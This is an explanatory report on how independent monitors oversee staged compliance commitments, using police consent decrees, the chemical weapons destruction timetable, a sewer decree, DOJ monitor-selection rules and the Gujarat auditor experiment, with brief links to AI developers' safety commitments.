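# Independent monitoring of staged compliance commitments, from court orders to AI developers

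## What a monitored commitment is and why parties use one

A monitored commitment is a promise to change over several years, split into dated steps, with an outsider who checks the steps and reports on them. American judges use monitored commitments to reform police departments, and prosecutors and regulators use them on companies that have broken the law. AI developers have recently made dated safety commitments too, which makes the older kind worth studying closely.

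Freddie Gray died in the custody of Baltimore police in 2015. The US Department of Justice investigated and in 2016 reported widespread excessive force, unlawful stops and discriminatory policing, as CBS News recalled in *Baltimore police found compliant in several more sections of federal consent decree*. In January 2017 the Justice Department sued the city and its police, and the same day both sides filed a settlement they had already negotiated. Judge James Bredar approved it that April and in October appointed Kenneth Thompson to lead a team that would check whether the police did what the city had promised. The team must report to the judge and the public twice a year. The judge also meets with both sides and the monitor every month and holds public hearings every quarter, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Baltimore City Consent Decree* page.

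The parties expected the Baltimore decree to last five years. On 19 October 2026, nine and a half years in, Bredar praised the police department's progress but declined to release it from the decree until it dealt with its officer shortage and overhauled its disciplinary system (Mann, 2026, *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*). The twice-yearly reports have also run late. The first came out in July 2018 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *United States v. Police Department of Baltimore City*) and the tenth in December 2024 (Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team, 2024, *Tenth Semiannual Report*), by which time a twice-yearly schedule would have produced thirteen. Federal oversight of the police in Oakland, California, lasted much longer, ending only in September 2026 after 23 years (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge ends federal oversight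 of Oakland Police Department after 23 years*).

The Baltimore settlement is a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. The judge already has the case and can hold a party that breaches the decree in contempt, which means punishing it for disobeying a court order. *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide by Barge, Friedman and McGough for people new to the work, contrasts this with a weaker instrument, the out-of-court settlement agreement, in which a judge plays no part unless the Justice Department later sues over a broken promise. The monitor is the outside person or team that checks and reports on whether a party is keeping specified commitments.

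Both sides had reasons to sign. Baltimore avoided a trial and did not have to admit that it had broken the law. The Justice Department got changes it could enforce without first proving its case. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2017), the two sides also asked for a court order so that the police would carry out the agreed measures fully and faithfully.

### Information and incentives

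One of the two problems with a signed promise is that the party that made it knows far more than anyone else about whether it is being kept. A police chief can find out whether sergeants are reviewing reports of force, but a judge with many other cases can't easily do so, and a resident has even less chance. Barge and colleagues warn that a judge who receives only raw facts, or only conclusions, may be among the least informed people in the process, even though the judge makes the final decision. Courts may also lack the expertise to assess a training curriculum or a data system even when they can examine it.

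Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, points out in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that authorities turn to monitors when they have lost confidence in a company's ability to repair itself. They can't rely much on the company's own progress report, even if it is honest, because a dishonest one would look the same. A report from an independent outsider is more credible. This also helps the party that made the commitment, because if it has done the work, it needs someone credible to confirm it.

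Even a party that conceals nothing may not know how well it is keeping its promise. At a hearing in January 2026, Bredar recalled that Baltimore's police records used to sit in boxes in musty basements and that officers depended on yellow notepads, as The Banner reported in *Federal oversight expected to scale back after Baltimore stabilizes police staffing*. A department with records in that state cannot count its own unlawful stops, even if it wants to. The decree therefore requires the police to keep the records needed to show compliance, and it lets the monitor collect data where the department has none. The police must also prove that they have complied before they can be released from the decree, so gaps in the records count against the party best placed to fill them.

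The other problem is that a city has less incentive to comply once it has settled. Before a settlement, it faces a trial and bad headlines. Afterwards the threat of trial recedes, and the city must pay for training hours, new computers and staff while other needs compete for the same money. The Banner's *Four takeaways from the Baltimore Police Department's latest consent decree update* reports that Bredar has described the decree's role, "for better or worse", as locking Baltimore into a long-term strategy that a spike in violent crime cannot derail. WTTW News reported that a Chicago mayor's budget plan would have eliminated 79 vacant posts for carrying out that city's decree, and reform advocates said the cuts would make compliance impossible. The people who signed also leave office, but Baltimore's decree binds their successors and obliges the city to provide the money.

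The enforcer can also lose interest. Cleveland and the Justice Department filed a motion in February 2026 to end Cleveland's decree. A month later the monitor, Christine Cole, filed the Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *Eighteenth Semiannual Report* (2026), in which she credited the city with progress but still had areas of concern, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor*. If both parties want to end a decree, the judge may be the only one left who can object. In Baltimore, for example, only the parties can enforce the decree, so a resident whom the police stop unlawfully cannot sue under it. The judge keeps the case until he finds that the police have complied. A monitor's report matters a great deal when the parties agree to end a decree, because it may be the only full account before the judge that neither party controls.

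### The five parts

The arrangement has five parts: a schedule, a monitor, reports, penalties and rules for change. The schedule divides a distant goal into milestones, which are dated steps that someone can check. The monitor checks them, and the findings are reported to people who can act on them, and often to the public. If a party misses a step, a judge may penalize it for contempt, or it may owe a stipulated penalty, which is a sum agreed in advance for each day or instance of breach. Rules for change let the parties move a date or rewrite a requirement without abandoning the promise. They may include a force majeure clause, which excuses delay caused by events beyond a party's control, on stated conditions.

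The Baltimore decree that the Department of Justice (2017) put before the court gave the monitor 90 days from starting work to draw up a monitoring plan with the parties, setting out what the monitor would check, how and when. The plan had to give firm deadlines for the coming year and a looser timetable for the rest of the five years. The monitor writes a new plan every year. In its *Submission of Eighth-Year Monitoring Plan for Approval* (2025), which covers March 2025 to March 2026, the Baltimore Police Department Monitoring Team notes that all the deadlines may be adjusted. The plan also has to state what follows a missed deadline, including notice to the court and the public. The Justice Department also has the right to ask the judge for enforcement.

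The police cannot move a date on their own. If the parties and the monitor all agree, they can alter the monitoring plan themselves, provided that the monitor tells the court within five days and gives the reasons. Changing the decree itself can take longer because it requires the judge's approval. In an early request, the parties asked to extend the deadline for a community task force's report on civilian oversight of the police from 7 March 2018 to 30 June so that the report would be better, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland.

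The parts depend on one another. A monitor has little to check before the final deadline unless there is a schedule. If there are no rules for making changes, even an honest delay counts as a breach, and after a few such breaches people stop taking the dates seriously.

### Four routes to a monitor

Monitors are put in place in four main ways, which differ in who backs the monitor. A court can order monitoring, as in Baltimore. A monitor can also be part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a prosecutor charges a company but postpones the trial, then drops the charges if the company keeps the agreed terms for a set period. Regulators can require monitors through their own orders and settlements. An organisation can also hire a monitor without being required to.

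| Route | Who appoints the monitor | Who can punish a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | The judge, often on the parties' recommendation | The judge, through contempt | Baltimore police, 2017 |
| Agreement with a prosecutor | Usually the company, with the prosecutor's approval | The prosecutor, by going ahead with the charges | HSBC, a bank, 2012 |
| Regulator's order or settlement | The regulator, or the company with its approval | The regulator, if necessary through a court | Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, 2016 |
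| Voluntary contract | The organisation itself | Nobody outside the contract | Pennsylvania State University, 2012 |

The examples of HSBC, Herbalife and Penn State come from *What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?*, an earlier piece by Root Martinez, who sorts monitorships there in much the same way. She also notes that monitors' work differs. Herbalife's monitor had a detailed list of things to check after the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement often starts by finding out why the misconduct happened and only then recommends changes, so the company agrees to the monitor before it knows what the monitor will ask of it.

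Root calls that kind of agreement voluntary as well, since the company consents, though often under pressure from the prosecutor. That pressure continues after signing because the charges remain. A purely voluntary contract carries no comparable pressure. For example, Penn State hired a law firm, Freeh Sporkin & Sullivan, to investigate how the university had handled child sexual abuse by Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach, and to publish its findings. The work fits the definition of monitoring only loosely, because it was more an inquiry with recommendations than a check on promises over several years. No court, prosecutor or regulator had ordered it, so none of them could use the contract to make the university act on the firm's recommendations. Alonso, in *What Does It Mean to be a Monitor? (Revisited)*, describes a related type, the "proactive" monitor, whose job is to prevent wrongdoing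 where there has been no case or settlement.

In a voluntary arrangement, the party that makes the promise also hires the monitor, sets the questions and can let the contract lapse. It can usually change its own schedule too. If it breaks a promise to the public, the public ordinarily has no claim under the contract, and the monitor may be able to claim little more than unpaid fees. The remaining pressure is embarrassment, which can be strong, particularly if the monitor has a right to publish, but it comes from customers, staff and the press, who cannot compel performance. **A voluntary monitor can therefore do a lot about the information problem but fairly little about the incentive problem.** The same is true of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its systems or staff, if they are there only at the company's invitation. An organisation can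 bind itself more tightly, for instance by giving an outside body a contractual right to damages, but it has to choose to do so.

### Monitors, auditors, inspectors and special masters

It is safer to identify monitors by what they do than by their titles. Barge and colleagues apply the word to anyone who does the job, including people titled auditor, independent consultant or trustee. Herbalife's monitor, for example, was officially an "independent compliance auditor".

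An auditor compares records or practices with a standard, typically one that applies to many organisations, and gives an opinion on them. A monitor also carries out audits, but against one party's promises, and repeats them until that party has kept its promises. Monitors also give advice. If a police department drafts a policy on stopping people in the street and leaves out something its court decree requires, Barge and colleagues want the monitor to raise the problem immediately rather than mark the department down after officers have trained on the faulty policy. They acknowledge that a monitor who writes the policy is less believable as a judge of the results, and that a department that receives finished text may never learn the reasoning behind it.

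A monitor is generally a private outsider whose powers come from a single order or agreement and end with it, whereas inspectors are normally public officials with statutory powers to enforce the law on everyone in a trade. Thompson's team may visit the Baltimore police without notice when necessary, but only to observe. A monitor does not hire or fire officers, write the budget or add requirements that the parties never agreed to.

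The role most similar to a monitor's is that of the special master, whom a judge appoints to carry out part of the court's work in a complicated case. In US federal courts, Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these appointments. Special masters can receive evidence, hold hearings, take testimony, issue orders and prepare reports for the judge, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States* explains that the appointing order must set out the master's duties, any limits on the master's authority and how the judge will review the findings. Judges also often appoint masters to monitor compliance once a case has ended, as the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals notes. Special masters can have more power to decide than monitors do, because the judge may authorize them to issue orders. Thompson can conclude that Baltimore's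 police have fallen short, and his view will carry weight, but Bredar rules on whether they have complied.

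## Turning a long-term promise into dated stages

Baltimore promised lawful policing, which no monitor can mark as complete on a given day. Whoever turns such a promise into a schedule has to decide what sort of duties to write and how much detail to settle before anyone knows what the work will involve.

### Acting, achieving and planning

A duty to act requires the party to do something specific, such as train every sergeant by June or replace a pump. Compliance is usually easy to check because there is a record or an object to inspect. But a party can do everything required and still miss the purpose, since trained sergeants may go on approving bad reports.

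A duty to reach a result requires the purpose itself, such as fewer unlawful stops or no sewage in the river, and lets the party find the cheapest way to achieve it. It is harder to check because it needs an agreed measure and starting point, and luck can raise or lower the number. Results also tend to come in late, when there is little time left to correct anything.

A party with a duty to submit a plan for approval promises to study the problem, propose a solution and carry out whatever the approver accepts. Anyone can check whether the plan arrived on time, but judging its quality takes expertise, and the party and the approver can exchange drafts for years.

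Long agreements usually mix these. The Hampton Roads Sanitation District, which runs sewers and treatment plants in southeastern Virginia, operates under a consent decree that contains all of them. The district breaches the decree if it fails to carry out an approved work plan or schedule, and it also owes a penalty for each unauthorized spill, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2012). The court granted a demand for penalties over ten spills from the decree's first few months, six of them caused by a single rainstorm. The district had not yet finished its plan for preventing such spills. Because the decree penalized spills as well as missed paperwork, the district had a reason to prevent spills during the planning years too.

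### Milestones, dependencies and float

A good milestone can be judged either met or not met. "An engineer has certified that the pump works" leaves much less room for argument than "substantial progress on the design."

Milestones also depend on each other. Suppose a city promises to open a pumping station. The design takes six months, buying the land takes four, and construction takes twelve months and can't begin until both are done. If the city starts the design and the purchase on the same day, the station can open after eighteen months. The purchase has two months of float (the time a task can slip without delaying the final date), and the design has none. If the purchase takes seven months instead of four, construction and the opening are both delayed by a month.

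A plain list of deadlines doesn't show which stages depend on others. If a purchase and a design each run a month late, the list shows one missed date for each, but only the late design delays the station. A monitor who knows the dependencies can ignore the late purchase and warn about the late design.

The whole schedule can also have float. If the city has promised the station within twenty-four months, it has six to spare. If it uses those six months on a slow start, it will have none left for later delays, such as the builders hitting rock.

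### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, obliges its members to destroy any chemical weapons they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects the work. The convention requires a result and lets each country choose its method, though no country may dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Progress is unusually easy to measure, because a stockpile can be weighed and destruction is permanent.

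The OPCW's published treaty text sets these stages for the most dangerous class of weapons, which includes sarin and mustard gas. The last column follows from the other two.

| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed | Average pace needed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 1% | 0.3 points a year |
| 29 April 2002 | 20% | 9.5 points a year |
| 29 April 2004 | 45% | 12.5 points a year |
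| 29 April 2007 | 100% | 18.3 points a year |

More than half of the work fell in the last three years. The drafters kept the early stages small so that countries could gain experience gradually and build confidence in one another before giving up most of their weapons.

Inspectors first verify the declared stockpile on site by counting items and, where useful, sealing them. At the destruction plant, they use their presence and instruments to confirm what the weapons are, how many there are, and that the plant has destroyed them. Each country also files a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year's destruction begins and a report within 60 days after it ends.

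A percentage means little if the declaration is incomplete. Albania joined the treaty in 1994 but did not acknowledge its sixteen tons of chemical weapons until 2003 (*The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2014).

A country that expected to miss an intermediate stage could request more time at least 180 days ahead. Even if it got the time, it still had to reach the next cumulative percentage on schedule, so any work it postponed was added to the next stage. To move the final date, a country had to apply by 29 April 2006, with its reasons and a detailed plan. The member states could then grant only the minimum extra time necessary, up to a long-stop date of 29 April 2012, after which no further extension was available.

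In December 2006 the members gave the United States and Russia until the long-stop date to destroy their chemical weapons, and both missed it. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its roughly 28,000 tons and Russia about 60 percent of its roughly 40,000, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia finished on 27 September 2017 (OPCW, 2017). The United States finished on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the long-stop date. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tons worldwide (OPCW, 2023). India and South Korea, each with about 2,000 tons, finished within their own shorter extensions.

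David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, blames the US delay on a convoluted programme for burning the agents or neutralizing them with chemicals. The treaty requires countries to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment while they destroy their weapons, which can make the deadline harder to meet. Koplow (2013) recounts in *Train Wreck* that the US administration had expected to finish by 2004 if it could resolve environmental issues in time. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the president to explore alternatives to incineration. If a safer method would take too long, the president was to consult Congress about asking for an extension.

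Congress had already set up a programme in 1996 to test alternatives. That programme oversaw new plants at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, which neutralized most of their weapons with chemicals. These plants were the last to finish, although the two sites had held only about a tenth of the original American stockpile.

The reasons for Russia's delay are less clear, though money was probably one of them. In June 2002, two months after the 20 percent stage fell due, G8 leaders pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included destroying chemical weapons. Koplow notes, however, that Russia missed its dates despite significant foreign assistance.

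The long-stop date left no lawful way to reschedule work that still had to be done, so in December 2011 the member states adopted a decision on how to handle the coming breach. Iran objected that the decision did not call the situation non-compliance and left the time for finishing open-ended. Later dates then replaced the original one. In 2017 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country had finished "ahead of schedule", according to DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017). He must have meant a later schedule, because the treaty's last date had passed five years before. The United States likewise met a commitment to finish by 30 September 2023, according to Israel National News. Someone who read only these announcements might think that both countries had met the treaty's deadline.

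Koplow wants future treaties to press countries to destroy banned weapons as soon as practicable without demanding the impossible. That's sensible, but hard to write into a treaty before anyone has built the destruction plants. The missed date doesn't make the timetable a failure, because inspectors could say how much was left at every point and both countries finished.

### The sewer decree

The Hampton Roads decree left most of its numbers until later, whereas the treaty fixed its percentages at the start. The US government and Virginia alleged that the Hampton Roads Sanitation District had spilled sewage more than 350 times since February 2003, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Consent Decree under the Clean Water Act* (2009). In the settlement, described in the Justice Department's *Hampton Roads Sanitation District, Virginia, Agrees to Settle Clean Water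 Act Violations*, the district agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty, collect data, run computer models and work with local governments on a regional plan for handling severe storms. The parties would write the plan's construction schedule into the decree only after those steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | The governments sue and file the settlement |
| February 2010 | The court adopts the decree |
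| November 2013 | Original deadline for the regional plan |
| October 2017 | The district submits the plan |
| November 2021 | The parties file a construction schedule with the court |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for Phase I, six projects |
| 31 December 2040 | Deadline for Phase II, nine more projects |
| 31 March 2043 | Deadline for a report on whether the work succeeded |

The plan was delayed because the parties decided to study a merger first. Local governments owned many of the smaller pipes that fed the district's system, and a 2013 amendment gave the parties up to three more years to study merging the systems under one owner, according to the Justice Department (2014). This order made sense because a plan for one system would differ from a plan for many. The district then submitted its plan on time under the revised schedule, and the parties spent four years on comments and replies.

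The construction dates come from the Justice Department's *Fifth Amendment to Consent Decree* (2021). The parties had agreed to the amendment, but it needed the court's approval to take effect, according to the department's *Notice of Lodging of Fifth Amendment to Consent Decree* (2021). By the department's figures, the district would spend about $410 million on the fifteen projects between 2020 and 2040.

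The amendment requires the district both to carry out specific projects and to achieve a result. The district must build the projects, and a professional engineer must verify that each one is complete. Together the projects must cut overflow volume by 69 percent, with 47 points in Phase I and 22 in Phase II. The percentage refers to the overflow that a computer model predicts for a peak flow of a size expected about once in five years. Using a model removes the effect of weather, so a run of dry years can't be mistaken for an improvement in the pipes. Because the forecast reductions come from the district's own modelling, the final assessment must also count the overflows that actually happen each year and examine their causes. If the cut is smaller than 69 percent, the district must propose further work and a new schedule.

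### How much to settle at the start

The parties left the choice of fifteen sewer projects to a later plan. Nobody had the data to choose them in 2009, and if the parties had done so anyway, the district might have spent years building the wrong projects or gone back to court repeatedly to change the list.

It also had drawbacks. Twelve years passed between the settlement and the filing of a construction schedule. The parties negotiated that schedule long after the lawsuit had stopped being news, when a party usually has less reason to hurry. They also changed the measure of success during the planning stage. The earlier wording required the work to provide "Adequate Capacity" for a level of service chosen in the plan, and the amendment replaced this with the 69 percent cut. The new test is much easier to check, but it falls short of the decree's stated goal of eliminating the district's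 overflows, which remains in place. Whether the change was a realistic correction or a retreat depends on what the old standard would have cost.

One compromise is to fix the main deadlines and leave the steps toward them flexible. Under the amendment, the parties can change projects and interim dates by written agreement, but only the court can move the 2030 and 2040 deadlines. The parties are also due to meet in early 2030, when the district may propose different projects as long as they still achieve the 69 percent cut by 2040. Baltimore takes a similar approach, with the monitor rewriting the monitoring plan every year.

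Another danger is a schedule that puts the easy stages first and the difficult work at the end. Such a schedule suits almost everyone at signing, because the party will have quick successes to report, the enforcer will have a schedule that appears to be working, and the people who will have to do the difficult part may not be in office yet. The chemical weapons timetable was open to this because its percentages did not require a country to start with the weapons or sites that would take longest. The United States was 90 percent done by the end of 2011, but the remaining tenth took another eleven and a half years, so a monitor who looked only at the percentage in 2011 would have been far too optimistic.

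The usual remedy is to set early dates for the slowest tasks, even if they produce no measurable results for years. The treaty did this once, by requiring each country to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years. It set no such date for the last plant, and in the United States the last two plants caused the longest delay. Dates for choosing a method and starting construction at every site would have exposed the problem sooner, though they wouldn't have solved it. Countries had to include design and construction times in their annual plans, which provided enough information to estimate a likely finish date.

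Hampton Roads uses the opposite order. The six projects in Phase I account for about two-thirds of the planned cut, or nearly eight percentage points each on average. Those in Phase II bring fewer than two and a half points each. This order has the advantage of giving the public most of the benefit early, but each project will achieve less in the 2030s, and the district will have more reason to ask for relief. The district may also put other work first, chiefly a programme to clean wastewater to drinking-water standards and pump it underground. If it delays or abandons that programme, it must propose a faster schedule for the remaining sewer work.

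### Dates, triggers and hold points

That last rule is a trigger, meaning a duty that starts with an event instead of a date. Triggers are useful when nobody can predict when something will happen. For example, the district must write up a storm if the rainfall is heavy enough. Triggers are risky when the party controls the event, because the later duty never begins if the party doesn't finish the task that triggers it. The Hampton Roads decree originally required the district to submit its performance report as it completed the assessment, with no date attached. The 2021 amendment added "No later than March 31, 2043". Drafters can often get the benefits of both a trigger and a date by writing "within 60 days of completion, and in any case by" a given date.

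Calendar dates have the opposite fault. They stay fixed when circumstances change, so a party can be in breach because of a delay that someone else caused. Such delays have their own rules. But calendar dates are simple, and the public can check them without knowing anything about the project.

The chemical weapons rules use both. Destruction deadlines run from the treaty's start, but the inspection steps for each new plant count back from the day the plant begins work. A country that waited until the last permitted day to begin destruction, 29 April 1999, would have had to fit in these steps:

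- By 2 August 1998, 270 days before, the OPCW's staff give the country a draft inspection plan.
- By 1 September 1998, 240 days before, they visit the plant.
- By 31 October 1998, 180 days before, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, finishes reviewing the plan.
- By 28 February 1999, 60 days before, inspectors get access so that they can supervise the installation of their equipment.

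If the opening is delayed by three months, all of these dates can slip with it. But the deadline for destroying the first 1 percent does not move, so the country loses three months of slack.

These steps work much like hold points, though the treaty does not use the term. A hold point is a step that a party may not begin until it passes an outside check. The monitor therefore looks before the step begins, rather than reporting a failure afterward as it would with an ordinary deadline. This matters most where the next step is hard to undo; for example, inspectors cannot weigh a shell after a plant has burned it.

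A hold point also puts the burden of delay on the party being checked, which can't proceed until it satisfies the checker. Missing a deadline, by contrast, gives that party more time, at least until someone penalizes it. A hold point therefore gives it a reason to hand over documents promptly, but only if it wants to go ahead. A company eager to open a factory or an AI developer eager to release a model will hurry. A sewer district facing a $410 million bill may be content to wait for approval, so it needs a deadline as well.

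Reviewers can also be slow, and an honest party then suffers for a backlog it didn't cause. The treaty therefore sets deadlines for the reviewers and sends disagreements first to the Executive Council, then to the full conference of member states. An inspection plan goes ahead if no council member objects to it.

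## Choosing, paying and giving access to the monitor

Deadlines and hold points both depend on a monitor to check them. The party under review usually pays the monitor, often has a say in who is chosen, and holds the records the monitor needs. It can use any of these to weaken the monitoring without openly breaking a commitment.

### How an appointment works

For companies accused of crimes in the United States, the Justice Department's Criminal Division follows a procedure that its head, Matthew Galeotti, issued in May 2025 (Galeotti, 2025, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*). Prosecutors first decide whether the company needs a monitor at all. They weigh how likely serious crime is to recur, whether another regulator could do the checking, and how well the company's own compliance programme works. If they want a monitor and the head of the division agrees,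 the selection goes like this:

1. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers.
2. Prosecutors interview the candidates. If any of them seem unsuitable, they ask the company for more names.
3. Prosecutors recommend one candidate to a standing committee of four officials, including an ethics officer, and the committee votes.
4. The head of the division reviews the recommendation but cannot choose or veto a candidate alone.
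5. The Office of the Deputy Attorney General gives the final approval.

The two sides aim to finish choosing the monitor within 60 business days of signing the agreement, or about three months. The company normally proposes the candidates, and the government can reject them at several points. Prosecutors may look for candidates themselves only if the company seems unable or unwilling to propose acceptable ones and its delay is causing harm. Even then, they give their list to the company to consider.

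Each candidate must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it or relationship with its staff. The company must certify that it won't employ the monitor for at least two years after the job ends. Candidates who represent clients before the same part of the Justice Department must tell those clients and then either obtain a waiver or withdraw from the case. The prosecutors must also certify that they have followed the conflict-of-interest rules.

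The agreement fixes the length of the appointment, a cap on hourly rates and the procedure for replacing the monitor. Any replacement goes through the same selection process. With the first work plan, the monitor submits a budget for the whole job, including the expected staff and hours. Before each phase of the review, the monitor sends an updated estimate, which the division must approve. The monitor can't collect more than the approved amount unless the division agrees in writing that the extra work is necessary. The company, the monitor and the government also meet at least twice a year, partly so the company can object if it thinks the monitor is overreaching.

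Cities get their monitors by a different route. The parties typically advertise for proposals, interview applicants and try to recommend one jointly to the judge, who makes the appointment. In 2021 Vanita Gupta, then the Associate Attorney General, reviewed this system and held more than 50 listening sessions with monitors, police chiefs, local officials, academics and civil rights advocates. Attorney General Merrick Garland approved her recommendations that September, in the Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021). The main ones were:

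- Each decree should cap the monitor's annual fees. The judge could have discretion to raise or lower the cap, depending on the work done and the city's progress.
- The person who leads a monitoring team should not serve on any other team at the same time.
- Monitors should have fixed terms. After the first two or three years, the judge should ask the parties and the public about the monitor's performance and cost before deciding whether to reappoint.
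- The public should be able to read the applicants' proposals, question the finalists, and later see the monitor's bills and methods.
- The judge should hold a hearing after no more than five years, at which the city can argue for release from all or part of the decree.

Gupta also wanted the department to encourage free or discounted work, try flat fees, and bring in universities and non-profit organisations. The recommendations applied only to future decrees, so they didn't change Baltimore's 2017 decree.

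A company has more influence over the choice of its monitor than a city does, because the company writes the shortlist, while a city has to agree on a name with its opponent and then persuade a judge. A company's monitor can also be chosen without public discussion of the candidates, whereas Gupta wanted residents involved before the appointment.

### Fewer monitors since 2025

Both sets of rules now apply to fewer cases. In May 2025 the Justice Department backed away from its cases against the police in Minneapolis and Louisville, reversing its position on consent decrees, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump DOJ dismisses investigations of police in several cities, including Minneapolis* (2025). The department complained that the decrees would have brought years of micromanagement by courts and "expensive independent monitors", according to Police Magazine.

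The Justice Department has also archived its press release about Garland's rules, *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review*. Archiving the release doesn't repeal the rules, but they apply to future decrees and have little effect if the department seeks few of them. The department still settles with some police forces. In October 2026 it reached a settlement requiring reforms in a Mississippi city where about half the population had warrants out for their arrest (Viviani, 2026, *Mississippi police department settles with DOJ over discrimination, excessive force allegations*).

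Galeotti's memo made monitors less expensive and harder to impose on companies. The department began reviewing all its existing corporate monitorships to see whether they were still necessary, according to Mondaq. It ended some early and kept others, Compliance Week reported in *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in*.

The department went further on 10 March 2026, when it issued its first policy on corporate crime to cover nearly all of its branches. Prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates (Debevoise, 2026, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The policy does not apply to antitrust crimes (DLA Piper, 2026, *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). By July, Chemerinsky and McCarthy had concluded that the department meant to use monitors only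 in limited circumstances (2026, *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*).

The argument for this is that if companies expect an expensive monitor after they confess, some will keep quiet, and the government may never learn of the crime. But a company's willingness to confess is weak evidence that its new controls work. Galeotti points out that company leaders must in any case certify, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place by the end of the agreement. That gives them a personal reason to be careful, but the government still relies on the company's word.

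### Paying someone to find fault with you

If a factory has to hire an auditor every year to measure its pollution, a strict auditor risks losing the contract to a lenient one, and other factories may hear that it was strict. The factory can hire a firm that tends to give clean reports, without bribing anybody. Honest firms will then lose business until they relax their standards or leave the market.

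A ban on working for the same company afterwards solves only part of this problem. A law firm that monitors one company may hope that others will nominate it later, and those companies can look at how demanding it was. The government's veto discourages leniency, because a firm known for being lenient may fail the interview. But the government sees only the candidates whom companies are willing to nominate.

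The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the monitor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must commission yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and directly paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 factories over two years.

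The researchers left about half of the factories, selected at random, under the old system. For the rest they changed several things at once:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool, at a flat rate fixed in advance, so a factory could not reward a favourable report or withhold payment for a bad one.
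- Independent engineers made back-checks, which means that they returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the back-checks.

The old system was largely useless as a source of information. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases. According to the back-checks, the real figure was 59 percent. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers that would pass.

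Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the new system happening to get more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. Most of the reduction came from the factories with the highest emissions, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Better reports probably helped because the regulator was willing to act on those that showed the worst pollution.

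We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the same factories got all of them. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have made up the numbers without visiting the factory.

Conditions in Gujarat also made this easier. There were hundreds of factories and a pool of interchangeable auditors, and a second engineer could repeat a chimney reading within weeks. A city has one police department, and its monitor spends years getting to know it. Assigning a new monitor at random every year would waste that knowledge. The central payment and the back-checks would be simpler to copy. A city could pay into a court-controlled account, and a second reviewer could repeat a random sample of the monitor's case reviews. The 2021 and 2025 Justice Department procedures have neither feature. They rely on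 conflict certificates, approved budgets and reviews of the monitor's performance, which are useful but don't directly test whether the monitor's findings are true.

### Access inside technology companies

Even an honest monitor has to establish the facts, which is particularly difficult in a technology company, where the evidence may be millions of lines of code that only the company's engineers understand. American courts have appointed monitors in three large antitrust cases against such companies.

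| | Microsoft | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 2002 | 2013 | 2025 |
| Monitor | Committee of three software experts | A lawyer and his team | Committee of five experts |
| Who chose | The plaintiffs and Microsoft picked one each, and those two picked the third | The judge, on the plaintiffs' recommendation | The judge appointed three whom the parties nominated, then two whom those three selected |
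| Who pays | Microsoft | Apple | Google |
| Planned length | 5 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Outcome | 8½ years | Ended after 2 years | Under way |

Microsoft's committee had the most access. Its members, Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, could read the source code for the company's products, interview employees and use offices on its campus. In return, they had to keep what they learned confidential. The federal government and the group of states that had sued Microsoft could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. If the committee found a breach, the plaintiffs would have to prove it by other means.

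The committee's biggest task concerned protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with servers. Microsoft had to license them to competitors, with documentation good enough for them to build compatible products. Microsoft's first versions of the documentation were late and full of gaps. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them, which a lawyer could not have done. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation and to a two-year extension of the part of the judgment that covered it. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly later extended the rest of the judgment, which expired in May 2011 after one more extension.

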